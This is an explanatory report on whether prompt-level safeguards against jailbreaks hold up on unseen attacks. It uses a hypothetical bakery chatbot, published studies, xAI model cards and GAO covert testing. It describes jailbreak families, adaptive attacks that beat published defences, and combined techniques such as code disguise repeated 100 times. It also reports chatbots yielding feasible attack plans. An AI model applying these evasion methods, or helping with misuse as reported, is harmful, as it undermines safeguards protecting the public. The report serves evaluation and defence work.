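# Testing whether prompt-level safeguards against AI misuse hold up on unseen attacks

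## Prompt-level mitigations and black-box tests

A prompt-level mitigation is a safeguard against misuse of an AI language model that changes only the text the model reads. For example, a chatbot's developer might put a paragraph of safety rules before every conversation, or a short reminder after every question. Attackers look for jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to give help it would otherwise refuse. Testing a mitigation against known jailbreaks is fairly easy, but it is harder to find out whether it will also stop attacks its developers never saw, especially for someone who can only send messages and read the replies.

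### The parts of a chat request

When someone types a message into a chatbot, the application sends the model a request through an API (application programming interface, the channel by which one program uses another). The request usually has three parts. The system prompt comes first and contains the developer's text setting the assistant's job and rules. The message history comes next and contains the earlier turns of the conversation. The user prompt comes last and is the new message. In an example from *Mid-conversation system messages*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the system prompt sets up a concise code review assistant, the history contains a question about one function and the reply, and the user prompt asks for a review of the code that calls the function.

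Anthropic explains that the service keeps no memory between requests by default, so the application sends the full history every time. A developer can therefore add or change text anywhere in the conversation before each request. A mitigation can go in the system prompt, in the history, or around the user's latest message.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. Text returned by tools, such as a web page, has no authority. (OpenAI calls what most people know as the system prompt a "developer message" and reserves "system" for its own messages, which it may insert without the developer seeing them.) Companies train their models to respect such a ranking, but OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. The model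 reads a safety instruction alongside other text, some of which an attacker can write.

### Kinds of prompt-level mitigation

A hypothetical bakery runs a chatbot for its customers and wants it never to give out the recipe for its lemon cake.

The obvious mitigation is a safety instruction, a line in the system prompt that tells the assistant to withhold harmful information and how to decline requests for it. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends this to developers, and its sample prompt gives a fictional company's assistant a short list of values and a set sentence for refusing. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 272 papers, describe the effectiveness of safety prompts as "highly sensitive to exact wording", so a test of one wording is weak evidence about another.

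Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, placed every user message between two short, fixed passages telling ChatGPT to be responsible and to produce nothing harmful or misleading. They combined 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with ten harmful requests and ran the whole set five times. The reminders reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against ChatGPT from 67.21% to 19.34%. On Vicuna, an open model whose makers had put little emphasis on safety training, the share fell only from 86.69% to 69.62%. They think a reminder helps only if training has already given the model values to be reminded of. Using only the opening or only the closing passage worked less well than using both.

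Those models are long out of date, but the self-reminder is still in use. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) applies it to 17 models that had broken the rules in more than 80% of baseline trials. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) uses it as a baseline for a new jailbreak detection method.

Worked examples of refusal rely on a model's tendency to continue patterns. The bakery could add a made-up exchange to the message history in which a customer asks for the lemon cake recipe and the assistant politely refuses. OpenAI's API lets developers send assistant messages that the model never wrote. Examples can also guard against refusing too much. *Defensive Prompt Patch* (2024) reprints a safety prompt that includes a question about how to get good grades, with a note that the query is safe.

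Another approach is to mark off the user's text, or to repeat the trusted text after it. *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Barcha Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a translation bot. The developer asks for a translation into Portuguese, inserts the user's text, says that the text has ended and restates the task. Researchers call this prompt sandwiching, and the self-reminder is a similar technique.

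A developer can also automate the drafting. The bakery might have a program try hundreds of phrasings of its no-recipe rule against a set of attacks and keep the one that leaks least. *Defensive Prompt Patch* and a similar method, Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), produce a suffix to attach to the user's message. In *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (2024), a language model compares a jailbreak that worked with a similar one that failed, looks for the reason, and writes one new rule for the system prompt.

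Finally, rewriting changes the user's message before the main model answers it. A second model may paraphrase or translate the message. In backtranslation, the main model drafts an answer, a second model infers the likely question from that draft, and the main model then answers the inferred question. If a customer has hidden the recipe request in a long story, the inferred question may be a bare request for the recipe, which is much easier to refuse. Barcha Correia and colleagues warn that such methods can require extra model calls and can spoil harmless requests.

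In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) used the same five attacks to test several of these mitigations alongside classifiers, which are separate programs that read text and block it if it looks harmful.

| Safeguard | Type | Average cut in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples | Prompt-level | 12.1% | −1.5% |
| Self-reminder | Prompt-level | 18.1% | −6.7% |
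| Refusal examples, then self-reminder | Prompt-level | 30.5% | −13.9% |
| Defensive Prompt Patch | Prompt-level | 2.1% | −7.1% |
| RPO | Prompt-level | 2.2% | −16.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, reading the exchange | Classifier | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| WildGuard, reading the input | Classifier | 79.9% | −9.6% |

The cuts are relative, so 18.1% means that the self-reminder removed a little under a fifth of the successes. Xie and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT give a much larger cut, about 71%. Part of the gap comes from how successes were counted, because Luo and Han gave each attack between 5 and 80 tries at every harmful request and scored a success if any try worked. They also measured the cuts on only two old models, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, and Xie and colleagues had already found the reminder weak on Vicuna. Luo and Han took the two optimised suffixes ready-made from their inventors' code, and a suffix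 tuned on one model may do little on another. The table is poor evidence about current models, but it does show how much a mitigation's apparent strength can depend on the test.

### Other safeguards, and why developers still reach for prompts

Safety training changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, typically by showing the model many harmful requests paired with refusals. Classifiers run before or after the main model and don't change it. For example, Anthropic suggests using a small, cheap model to screen each user message before the main model receives it. Account bans act on the user rather than the text. Rewriting is the prompt-level mitigation most similar to a classifier, because it may also need a second model. But the rewriter gives the main model a new text to answer, while a classifier returns a verdict.

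Prompts appeal to developers mostly for practical reasons. A company that rents a model through an API usually cannot retrain it, and Xie and colleagues point out that their reminder needs neither fine-tuning nor access to the model's internals. Prompt-level mitigations add only a few words to each request, unless they call a second model. When a new jailbreak starts circulating, a developer can add a sentence to the system prompt the same afternoon, while retraining would take far longer. Developers can withdraw a prompt just as fast. Luo and Han note that the Llama 2 models first came with a recommended safety system prompt, which their provider later dropped. This is a nuisance for testers, because the prompt they are testing may be gone a month later.

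### Misuse and prompt injection

In misuse, the user is the attacker. For example, a customer might try to talk a bakery's chatbot out of its rules to get a recipe. In prompt injection, a third party plants text for the model to find. If the chatbot also reads the bakery's email, a stranger could send a message ordering it to forward the customer list. The victim would then be an employee who innocently asked for a summary of the inbox.

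The terminology is inconsistent. Anthropic uses "jailbreaks and direct prompt injection" when the user is the adversary and "indirect prompt injection" when the hostile text comes from an outside source. The US standards institute NIST, whose scheme Barcha Correia and colleagues adopt, also separates direct from indirect prompt injection but treats jailbreaking as a type of direct prompt injection. The unqualified term "prompt injection" is best reserved for text planted by a third party.

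Much of the evidence about prompt-level mitigations comes from studies of injection and applies only partly to misuse. Against injection, the developer knows which text to distrust. Anthropic advises developers to deliver outside content only as tool results, to encode it so that it cannot pass for part of the surrounding instructions, and to state in the system prompt that any orders inside it are information to report. These measures don't work on a user's own requests, because a chatbot that treated those as mere data would be useless. It has to consider each request and judge whether to grant it. Scoring also differs, since an injection test can often check whether the model took a particular action, such as sending an email, while a misuse test requires a judgment about whether an answer was really harmful. The attacks themselves are more alike. In both cases someone tries wordings until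 one works, so researchers can still learn a good deal from injection studies about how to search for weak points.

### Two kinds of tester

In black-box testing, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs without access to the model's weights, internal states or any hidden parts of the service. Hong and colleagues distinguish this from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's parameters, and from a grey area in between, where the attacker sees the outputs plus a few extra signals, such as word probabilities.

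What a black-box tester can learn depends on whether they can change the system prompt. The bakery's own developer can send an attack with the no-recipe rule in place, then delete the rule and send the same attack again. Any consistent difference between the two sets of replies is good evidence about the rule's effect. An outsider, such as an academic or a journalist, can test only the finished service. If the chatbot refuses to give the recipe, the outsider cannot tell whether the system prompt, the model's training or a classifier caused the refusal.

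Outsiders can also test the wrong setup by mistake. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps begin every conversation with a system prompt, which the company updates periodically, and that these updates do not apply to the API. Someone who tests Claude through the API because it is easier to automate is therefore testing a model that is given different text from the one in the app.

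### The terms of a test

An attacker goal is the harmful request that the attack tries to get answered, stated plainly without the attack. In the bakery example, it is the request for the lemon cake recipe. An attack family is a group of attacks that work by the same mechanism. One family is role-play, in which the attacker asks the model to act as a character not bound by its rules. Another is encoding, in which the attacker disguises the request in a cipher or an unusual format. A variant is one fully specified attack, such as a role-play script with fixed wording, into which the tester can insert a request for the lemon cake recipe or any other bakery secret.

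The judge decides whether a reply counts as a success for the attacker. It may be a person, a classifier or another language model, and it needs a rule for borderline cases, such as a recipe with the right ingredients but the wrong quantities. The choice of judge can decide the result. When Hong and colleagues scored the RPO defence with three judges, it appeared to help under some and to do harm under others.

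Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that the judge marks as successful:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bakery has ten secrets and a tester tries five variants once on each, for a total of 50 attempts. If eight succeed, the ASR is 16%. But if those eight successes fall on six different secrets, an attacker who tried all five variants would have got 60% of the secrets. Researchers call both kinds of figure ASR, and Luo and Han give separate formulas for them. Xie and colleagues' 19.34% is an average over attempts, like the 16% here, while Luo and Han's own results count a goal as lost once any attempt succeeds.

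The last distinction is between static and adaptive attacks. A static attack is written before the test starts and stays the same whatever the chatbot replies. An adaptive attack changes in response to those replies or to what the attacker knows about the defence. A customer who reads each refusal and rewords the next request is adapting, and so is one who has seen the bakery's reminder and writes a message to cancel it. Hong and colleagues note that attacks that use feedback need more queries and often a second language model to help write them. Xie and colleagues tested their own reminder against a modest form of adaptive attack, using two prompts that told ChatGPT to ignore any instructions outside the user's text. The reminder mostly held, but two attacks written by the defence's own inventors are a weak test.

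## What a clean result on a fixed attack set supports

Suppose the bakery's tester adds the no-recipe rule to the system prompt and repeats the 50 invented attempts, and the chatbot refuses every one. The bakery wants to tell its customers that the chatbot is secure. Whether 50 refusals support that claim depends on what "secure" means, so the tester first needs to write down the specific claim, ideally before running any attempts.

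### Four claims

The table lists four claims that people make from such tests, with the weakest at the top.

| Claim | At the bakery | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks fail now | These 50 attempts got no recipe this week | A record of the run, with the model version, the exact prompt, the date and the judge |
| Attacks from the same source fail at a stated rate | Fewer than 5% of the jailbreaks on a certain forum get a recipe | A random sample from that forum, which nobody used in writing the rule |
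| New families fail | Attacks that work by a mechanism the rule's author never considered get no recipe | Tests with whole attack families that the author never saw |
| An attacker with a stated budget fails | A customer with a free evening and no technical training gets no recipe | People or programs with at least that much time, skill and information, who try hard and fail |

A clean result on a fixed attack set shows only that those attacks failed when the tester ran them on a particular setup. Chatbots answer with some randomness, so an attack that failed once may work when repeated. Companies may also offer the same model with different safeguards in different places, so the research organisation GovAI recommends, in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, that developers report on each major deployment separately.

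When estimating a rate, how the attacks are sampled matters most. If the tester collects every jailbreak on a forum and sets aside a random half before anyone writes the rule, the ASR on that half is a fair estimate for the forum. It is a poor guide to another forum, or to the same one next year. It also can't support a claim about new families of attack, because families such as role-play will be common in both halves. To support that claim, the tester would have to withhold a whole family, such as role-play, from the rule's author and then test with it.

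An attacker with a budget can do anything the budget allows, including copying a known jailbreak from the forum. The claim that a system resists such an attacker therefore covers much of the other three claims, and it is what most people mean when they call a system secure.

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, advises developers to begin by turning their policies into requirements. For example, a policy that forbids users to carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The developer should also state which attackers the requirement covers and what it assumes. The developer then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute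 accepts tests on existing datasets as one type of evidence, alongside red-teaming (attacks by people the developer has asked to break the system) and automated attacks. It also wants third parties to gather or check some of the evidence.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out what supporting the claim about a budget would require. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The example involves a hypothetical developer and a novice attacker who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would ask. A paid red team tries to get answers to them, and the developer records how many requests each member has gotten the model to fulfill over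 time. Responses can earn partial credit, on a scale from 0 for no help to 1 for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.

A test that measures how much attackers obtain for a given amount of effort produces a curve, while a fixed attack set produces a single percentage. The developer uses the curve to estimate how many attackers the extra work would deter. Suppose an attacker needs 200 answers and can get ten a day from an unprotected model, which takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 30 days, they finish on day 50. The safeguards prevent harm to the extent that attackers give up before then.

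The argument assumes that the test requests are representative of real ones and that the safeguards tested are no stronger than those in use. It also assumes that the red team is more skilled on average than the novices, has at least as many resources and as much information about the safeguards, and is paid well for succeeding. Finally, it assumes that the developer doesn't train on the red team's queries, except through the routine patching that also happens after release, because the safeguards could otherwise overfit to that team's habits.

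Clymer and colleagues concede that their risk model is a toy with very uncertain inputs. They also think the argument is hard to make when a few answers can do serious harm. The bakery has this problem, since a single answer gives away the lemon cake. Its 50 refusals also provide almost none of the evidence on the list, because nobody in that test was trying to succeed.

### From "all refused" to "resilient"

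To get from "the chatbot refused every attack" to "the chatbot is resilient", the bakery needs four premises:

1. The attack set represents the attacks that will come.
2. Nobody fitted the mitigation to that set.
3. Attackers will not adapt to the mitigation.
4. The judge scored the responses correctly.

The judge is the easiest of these to check. A judge that misses harmful answers can produce a clean result even if the mitigation does nothing, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that automated judges are themselves models that an attack can fool. But the bakery has only 50 replies, so someone can read them all in an afternoon.

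Fitting is harder to rule out, because it can happen without anyone meaning to cheat. Suppose the bakery's program tries 200 phrasings of the no-recipe rule on the same 50 attempts and keeps the best. Suppose also that every phrasing is equally good and blocks any given attempt with a probability of 90%. (All these numbers are invented.) A single phrasing has about a 0.5% chance of blocking all 50, but the chance that at least one of the 200 does so is

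1 − (1 − 0.9⁵⁰)²⁰⁰ ≈ 64%.

The bakery would then probably report an attack success rate (ASR) of zero for a rule that lets through one attempt in ten. This calculation assumes that the phrasings fail independently. In practice they tend to fail on the same attacks, which makes it less likely that one of them scores best by luck. But the chosen phrasing still looks better on the attacks used to select it than it really is, and testing it on a fresh set would show this.

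A fresh attack set doesn't help with adaptation. The premise that attackers won't adapt is the one that usually fails, and when it does, the premise that the set is representative tends to fail too. The forum's jailbreaks may perfectly represent what people were sending to chatbots last month, but those chatbots didn't have the bakery's rule. Once the rule is in place, the old attacks stop working and people write different ones, so the mitigation itself makes the test set out of date. Nasr and colleagues argue that real attacks will inevitably differ from those in a fixed set, and that a defence which lets almost nothing through on a public benchmark often turns out to be one of the weakest against new attacks.

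A reasonable objection is that many attackers never adapt. They paste in a jailbreak they found online and give up if it fails. A mitigation that stops only known attacks will stop these people, and Nasr and colleagues grant that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers even though a determined one can get past them. If the bakery cares only about unsophisticated attackers, it can say so in its claim. However, Clymer and colleagues point out that people with no wish to do harm look for jailbreaks and publish them, and that a novice can then use what they find. An attacker who never adapts can therefore still use a new jailbreak written by someone who does.

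Successful attacks and refusals also carry different weight. If the bakery claims that nobody can get the recipe out of its chatbot, one leak refutes it, even after many refusals. One leak is still compatible with a weaker claim, such as "fewer than 5% of the forum's jailbreaks work". Refusals can only put an upper limit on the attack success rate (ASR). After 50 refusals in a row on randomly chosen attacks, the true ASR could still be nearly 6% at 95% confidence, and that limit applies only to attacks from the same source. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", so how strongly a good result supports a defence depends largely on how hard the testers tried to break it.

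### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods they adapted to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The attacks came from four approaches. The gradient approach uses the model's internals to calculate which changes to a text would push the model towards the answer the attacker wants. The reinforcement learning approach trains a second language model to write attacks, and rewards it according to how the target responds. In the search approach, a language model keeps altering the most promising attacks found so far. The last approach was an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences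 by hand.

Only the gradient approach requires white-box access, and Nasr and colleagues call it unreliable and generally recommend the others. The reinforcement learning and search attacks need no gradients from the target, but they need a score for each attempt, and how far the results apply to black-box testing depends partly on what information the score includes. Against the filters, for example, the search attack used the filter's own confidence rating, which a customer of a finished service would not normally see.

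| Defence | How it works | Threat | Result of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Injection | Above 95% (search) |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | Injection | Above 95% (search) |
| RPO | Prompt | Misuse | 98% (reinforcement learning), 96% (gradient) |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Misuse | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| StruQ | Training | Injection | Every case (reinforcement learning) |
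| MetaSecAlign | Training | Injection | 96% (search) |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Injection | Above 90% for each (search) |
| PIGuard | Filter | Injection | 71% (search) |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Injection | Every case (reinforcement learning) |
| MELON | Hidden check | Injection | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence (search) |

Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so each row is best compared with the same defence's result on fixed attacks rather than ranked against the other rows. MetaSecAlign's fixed-attack figure, for example, was 2%.

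The first two rows come from studies of prompt injection. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols and tells the model to pay attention to it, while sandwiching restates the task, as in the translation bot. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant does errands with software tools while a third party plants text to divert it. They measured ASRs as low as 1% with the benchmark's own fixed attacks, but above 95% against both defenses with the search attack. Competition participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

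Of the 12 defences, only RPO is both a prompt-level mitigation and a defence against misuse. It tunes its suffix, which appeared in Luo and Han's comparison, on a collection of existing attacks. Nasr and colleagues attacked it on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and succeeded 98% of the time with reinforcement learning and 96% with gradients. They also saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that beat the three prompting defences and the types that beat the same models without them. To get past the prompts, attackers apparently only had to keep adjusting methods that already worked.

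This is strong evidence that a clean result on a fixed attack set doesn't show that a safety prompt will withstand new attacks, but weaker evidence that any particular prompt will fail. RPO is a single example, and not a promising one, since it had barely helped even against Luo and Han's ordinary attacks. A plainly worded policy on a 2026 model that reasons before it answers might do better. The adaptive figures also combine better attacks with more tries, so part of the jump from 1% to 95% is due to the extra tries. And Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Their results show that some attackers can succeed, but not whether the bakery's customer with a free evening would.

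The contestants in the competition were more like that customer. On a selection of scenarios where both were tested, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants 100%, even though the contestants had only limited information and feedback. But the 100% is the combined result of several hundred people, so it doesn't show what one person could do.

### Reading xAI's model cards

Companies often report clean results in model cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. The model cards from xAI, which makes the Grok models, are a useful case because the company openly relied on its system prompt and later moved towards training. Nasr and colleagues cite a 2025 xAI publication as one of the evaluations that reuse fixed sets of known attacks.

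xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a system prompt that contains a warning about jailbreaks and a policy of refusing requests that show clear intent to do serious harm. xAI tested the model on thousands of harmful queries in six languages, first plain and then with jailbreaks added, and had another model grade the replies. A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described a fixed safety prompt that the API inserts before every conversation, ahead of any system message the customer writes. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results on the same set of queries for a newer model, both alone and as a team of agents.

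| Model | Plain requests answered | With a jailbreak in the user's message | With a jailbreak in the system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, API | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Grok 4, web | 0.00 | 0.01 | Not tested |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4.20, multiple agents | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

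These scores are good, but it is hard to tell what produced them. For Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, xAI writes that the refusal policy makes the model refuse far more harmful requests and that the jailbreak warning greatly reduces attack success. It gives no figures for either model without the prompt, and both also had safety training and input filters, so the prompt may account for nearly all of the result or hardly any of it. xAI credits the Grok 4.20 results to safety training, in which the model learned to reason about the refusal policy, so those results are not evidence that a prompt works.

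xAI did publish one comparison with and without an instruction, on honesty. Adding a few sentences about truthfulness to Grok 4 Fast's system prompt reduced its rate of dishonest answers from 0.47 to 0.21 when the model reasoned first, but only from 0.63 to 0.54 when it didn't. A similar pair of figures for misuse would have shown what the safety prompt was worth.

The table is fairly good evidence for a claim about known attacks, although rounding could hide a few harmful answers. In a hypothetical set of 4,000 queries, 19 harmful answers would still appear as 0.00. To support a stronger claim, a reader would need to know how many different jailbreaks xAI used, where they came from, and whether the people who wrote the prompt had seen them, and xAI doesn't say. In its text, xAI is more careful than in the table and describes the warning as protection against "common jailbreak strategies".

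Another test in the Grok 4.20 card produced worse results. In xAI's automated audit, a program builds detailed scenarios from handwritten outlines to pressure the model. Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of the chat scenarios, and Grok 4, which had near-zero scores the year before, cooperated in 19%. The audit used different requests from the refusal set, so pressure alone may not explain the higher rates. When the audit added system prompts that encouraged misuse, the rate was 32% for Grok 4.20 and 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes this to the newer model following system prompts more faithfully. That is a problem for prompt-level mitigations, because the same tendency that makes a safety instruction effective also makes a harmful one effective if an attacker writes the system prompt. The bakery's customers can't write it, but someone who pays for API access can.

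By the time of its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), xAI had replaced its fixed jailbreak set with one it updates continuously. The newer set includes recently observed techniques and multi-turn conversations. Under attack, Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of the harmful requests. This is better evidence than a low score on old templates, though it still concerns techniques that someone has already observed. xAI also treats the remaining failures as cases to monitor and patch. That is sensible, but once xAI has patched an attack, it belongs to the development set, and a later refusal shows only that the patch worked.

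It is again impossible to tell how much the prompt contributed, because xAI describes a layered defence of training, system prompts and filters. Comparing scores within the card doesn't help, because the two test sets presumably contain different requests. Grok 4.5 complied with general harmful requests 1.1% of the time, more than it did under attack, and jailbreaks are unlikely to have made the model safer. Comparing scores across organisations calls for the same caution. The research group FAR.AI found in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that Grok 4.5 was far cheaper to jailbreak than two of its rivals, but FAR.AI used its own attacks and requests.

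### Failures without a rate

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes and spending for Congress, tested finished chatbots from the outside. It released the results in November 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence*, subtitled "Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans". According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO picked the four most widely used platforms and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced plans that GAO judged feasible, each in under 12 hours.

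That is enough to refute any claim that these products could not help plan such an attack in the spring of 2026. It also refutes some claims about budgets, since 12 hours is much less than the two weeks of Clymer and colleagues' novice. Brinsa (2026) adds in a commentary on the tests, *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, that all four chatbots refused at first. If so, a tester who sent the plain requests only once would have recorded a clean result.

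The "four out of four" result is not a failure rate. GAO ran one scenario on each platform and let its testers work until they had a plan, so there is no count of attempts from which to calculate one. The results can't be used to rank the platforms either, because GAO labelled them A to D without naming them and gave two of them a different task from the other two. Like any outsider testing a finished product, GAO also couldn't tell which safeguard had failed.

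### What fixed sets are good for

A fixed attack set still works well as a regression test, which in software checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The bakery can run its 50 attempts again each time it edits the system prompt or its provider updates the model. If several recipes leak where none did before, the cause must be the change or bad luck, because the attacks are the same as last time. Repeating the run will help to show which. An adaptive test is worse at this because its attacks differ from one run to the next. xAI's reuse of its refusal set makes sense for the same reason. The company changed its safeguards between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, and the set showed that refusals had not dropped sharply.

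Fixed attacks are also an easy way to find failures. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, for FAR.AI, using only the official API. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. But a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on 100% of the requests. They estimated the attacker's effort at about 15 minutes.

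Two other attacks, one that invents a user with special authority and one that writes the beginning of the model's reply, succeeded 99.6% of the time. They took longer to prepare, about 45 and 150 minutes, and needed more control over the request than an ordinary chat user has. This tested the model's built-in safeguards, not a safety prompt. But it still makes sense for a developer planning to put a prompt in front of such a model to try old public jailbreaks first, because the developer can check whether any still work without paying a red team.

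## Building a set of unseen variants

To show that a mitigation stops more than known attacks, a developer needs to test it on attacks that nobody used in writing it. Unseen attacks range from a known jailbreak with two words changed to one that works by a new mechanism.

Testers therefore keep two separate sets of attacks and goals. The people who write, tune or choose the mitigation use the development set, and none of them sees the held-out set until the mitigation is final.

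### Degrees of novelty

If the person who wrote the bakery's no-recipe rule worked only with role-play and encoding attacks in English, each sent as the first message of a chat, a held-out attack could be new in seven ways.

| What is new | Example at the bakery | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A known role-play script, paraphrased | The rule doesn't depend on the exact words of that script |
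| Parameters | A known encoding attack with a different cipher | The rule works across the settings tested |
| Combination | A role-play character who speaks in cipher | These two techniques fail together as well as apart |
| Family | A long run of invented chats in which an assistant gives recipes away | The rule stops at least one mechanism its author didn't plan for |
| Goals | A known script that asks for the sourdough starter, which the author never tested | The rule protects other secrets of the same kind |
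| Language | A known script in Portuguese | The rule works in Portuguese |
| Conversation length | A known script after an hour of chat about birthday cakes | The rule still works that far into a conversation |

The rows from wording to family are ordered roughly from the smallest change to the largest. Goals, language and length vary independently, and a tester can combine them with any of the other rows. Success in one row is only weak evidence of success in the others. For example, a rule that stops a new attack family in short English chats may still fail in Portuguese, so a claim about "unseen attacks" should name the kinds of novelty tested.

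In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) built an early test that separated known variants from unseen ones. They wanted to know how well a developer could block a new type of jailbreak after seeing a few examples. They prepared two versions of each of six attack strategies, built defences from examples of one version, and tested them on both. The examples and the two test sets each used a different set of 100 harmful requests, so the defences also faced new goals.

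The best defence was a classifier applied to the user's input. Given one example of each attack strategy, it reduced attack success by 99.6% on the known versions and 93.6% on the unseen ones. Relative to the undefended system, the share of attacks that still succeeded was therefore about 16 times as high for the unseen versions. A filter based on text patterns lost more of its effect on unseen versions. The only prompt-level mitigation in the study, a suffix that a language model wrote and refined, sometimes worked better on the unseen versions than on the known ones. This is mildly encouraging for prompt-level safeguards, since an instruction about what to refuse may depend less on the form of an attack than a filter does.

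Peng and colleagues called the unseen versions "out-of-distribution", a label that covered several degrees of novelty. For one strategy, they only increased the number of examples in the attack, and for another they switched to a different code. They also created a new combination by adding encoding to an attack that unfolds over several messages. None of the versions belonged to a new family of attacks, because the developer had an example of every strategy.

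### Known techniques in a new combination

A mitigation can hold against two techniques separately but fail when an attacker combines them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed this in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) with SAGE, a prompt-level mitigation that wraps the user's message in an instruction to judge whether the request is harmful before answering. SAGE's inventors had reported that it stopped 99% of attacks on average.

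Zhang and colleagues combined two attack techniques. One disguises a request as a piece of computer code to complete. The other, best-of-N, adds random noise to the letters of a request and keeps trying until one attempt works. They disguised each request as code and sent that same version 100 times. They tested three open models with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Model protected by SAGE | Code disguise, one try | Letter noise, 100 tries | Code disguise, 100 tries | Same, counting only usable detail |
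|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.69% | 3% | 67% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.77% | 0% | 22% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22% | 0% | 15% | 1% |

The last column counts a request only if at least one answer gave specific, operationally useful details. It is a better measure of the danger, and for Gemma it is consistent with zero.

Zhang and colleagues describe the combination as 9 to 68 times the sum of its parts. This is less surprising than it sounds, because repetition alone could produce a figure of 67%. If an attack had a 4.69% chance of working on every request, 100 independent tries would succeed on about 99% of them. But when they sent Llama the plain requests 100 times each, without the disguise, only 7 of the 100 requests succeeded. A tester who had separately tried the disguise once and the noise 100 times would have recorded two low success rates and missed the problem.

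These are fairly small, old models, although the combination also succeeded on 22% of requests to a 70-billion-parameter Llama. For any model, if the development set contains two techniques that an attacker could combine, the held-out set should contain the combination. Zhang and colleagues write more generally that a defence's success rate depends on the composition of the attacks as well as on the list of them.

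### The same attack in a longer conversation

The bakery's rule sits at the start of the conversation, and after an hour of chat, tens of thousands of words may separate it from the customer's latest message. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) measured the effect of this distance. The paper mainly tested small additions to a model's internals, but used system prompts for comparison. On Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, a safety prompt lowered the success rate of each of four fixed jailbreaks by about 20 to 24 percentage points.

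They then inserted up to 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words) from a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and the attack. The prompt's protection shrank as the filler grew. With enough filler, the model did worse with the safety prompt than without it. Lowet and Kurzeja suspect that the model attends less to instructions that are far away.

The result comes from a single type of attack, because the filler alone changed the success rates of the other types too much for a fair comparison. Filler affected this type too. Without a safety prompt, the model resisted 45% of attacks with no filler, 53% with 8,192 tokens of filler and 36% with 65,536. A tester who varies the filler length therefore has to repeat the test without the safety prompt at every length.

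The system prompts also did poorly against attacks that build up over several messages. A reminder after every user message might work better, since it stays close to the attack, but Lowet and Kurzeja didn't test one. The bakery could find out with little effort by running its held-out attacks both as opening messages and at the end of long, harmless chats.

### New goals with old attacks

Some tests use new harmful requests but reuse the attack methods. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) developed a mitigation that inserts punctuation into the user's message to disrupt jailbreaks. A program evolved the insertion rule on 230 prompts, which consisted of ten cybersecurity requests, each sent plain and with each of 22 attack methods. The researchers then tested the rule on 1,120 other requests and 33 models. The share of answers in the most harmful band fell from 49.8% to 26.9%.

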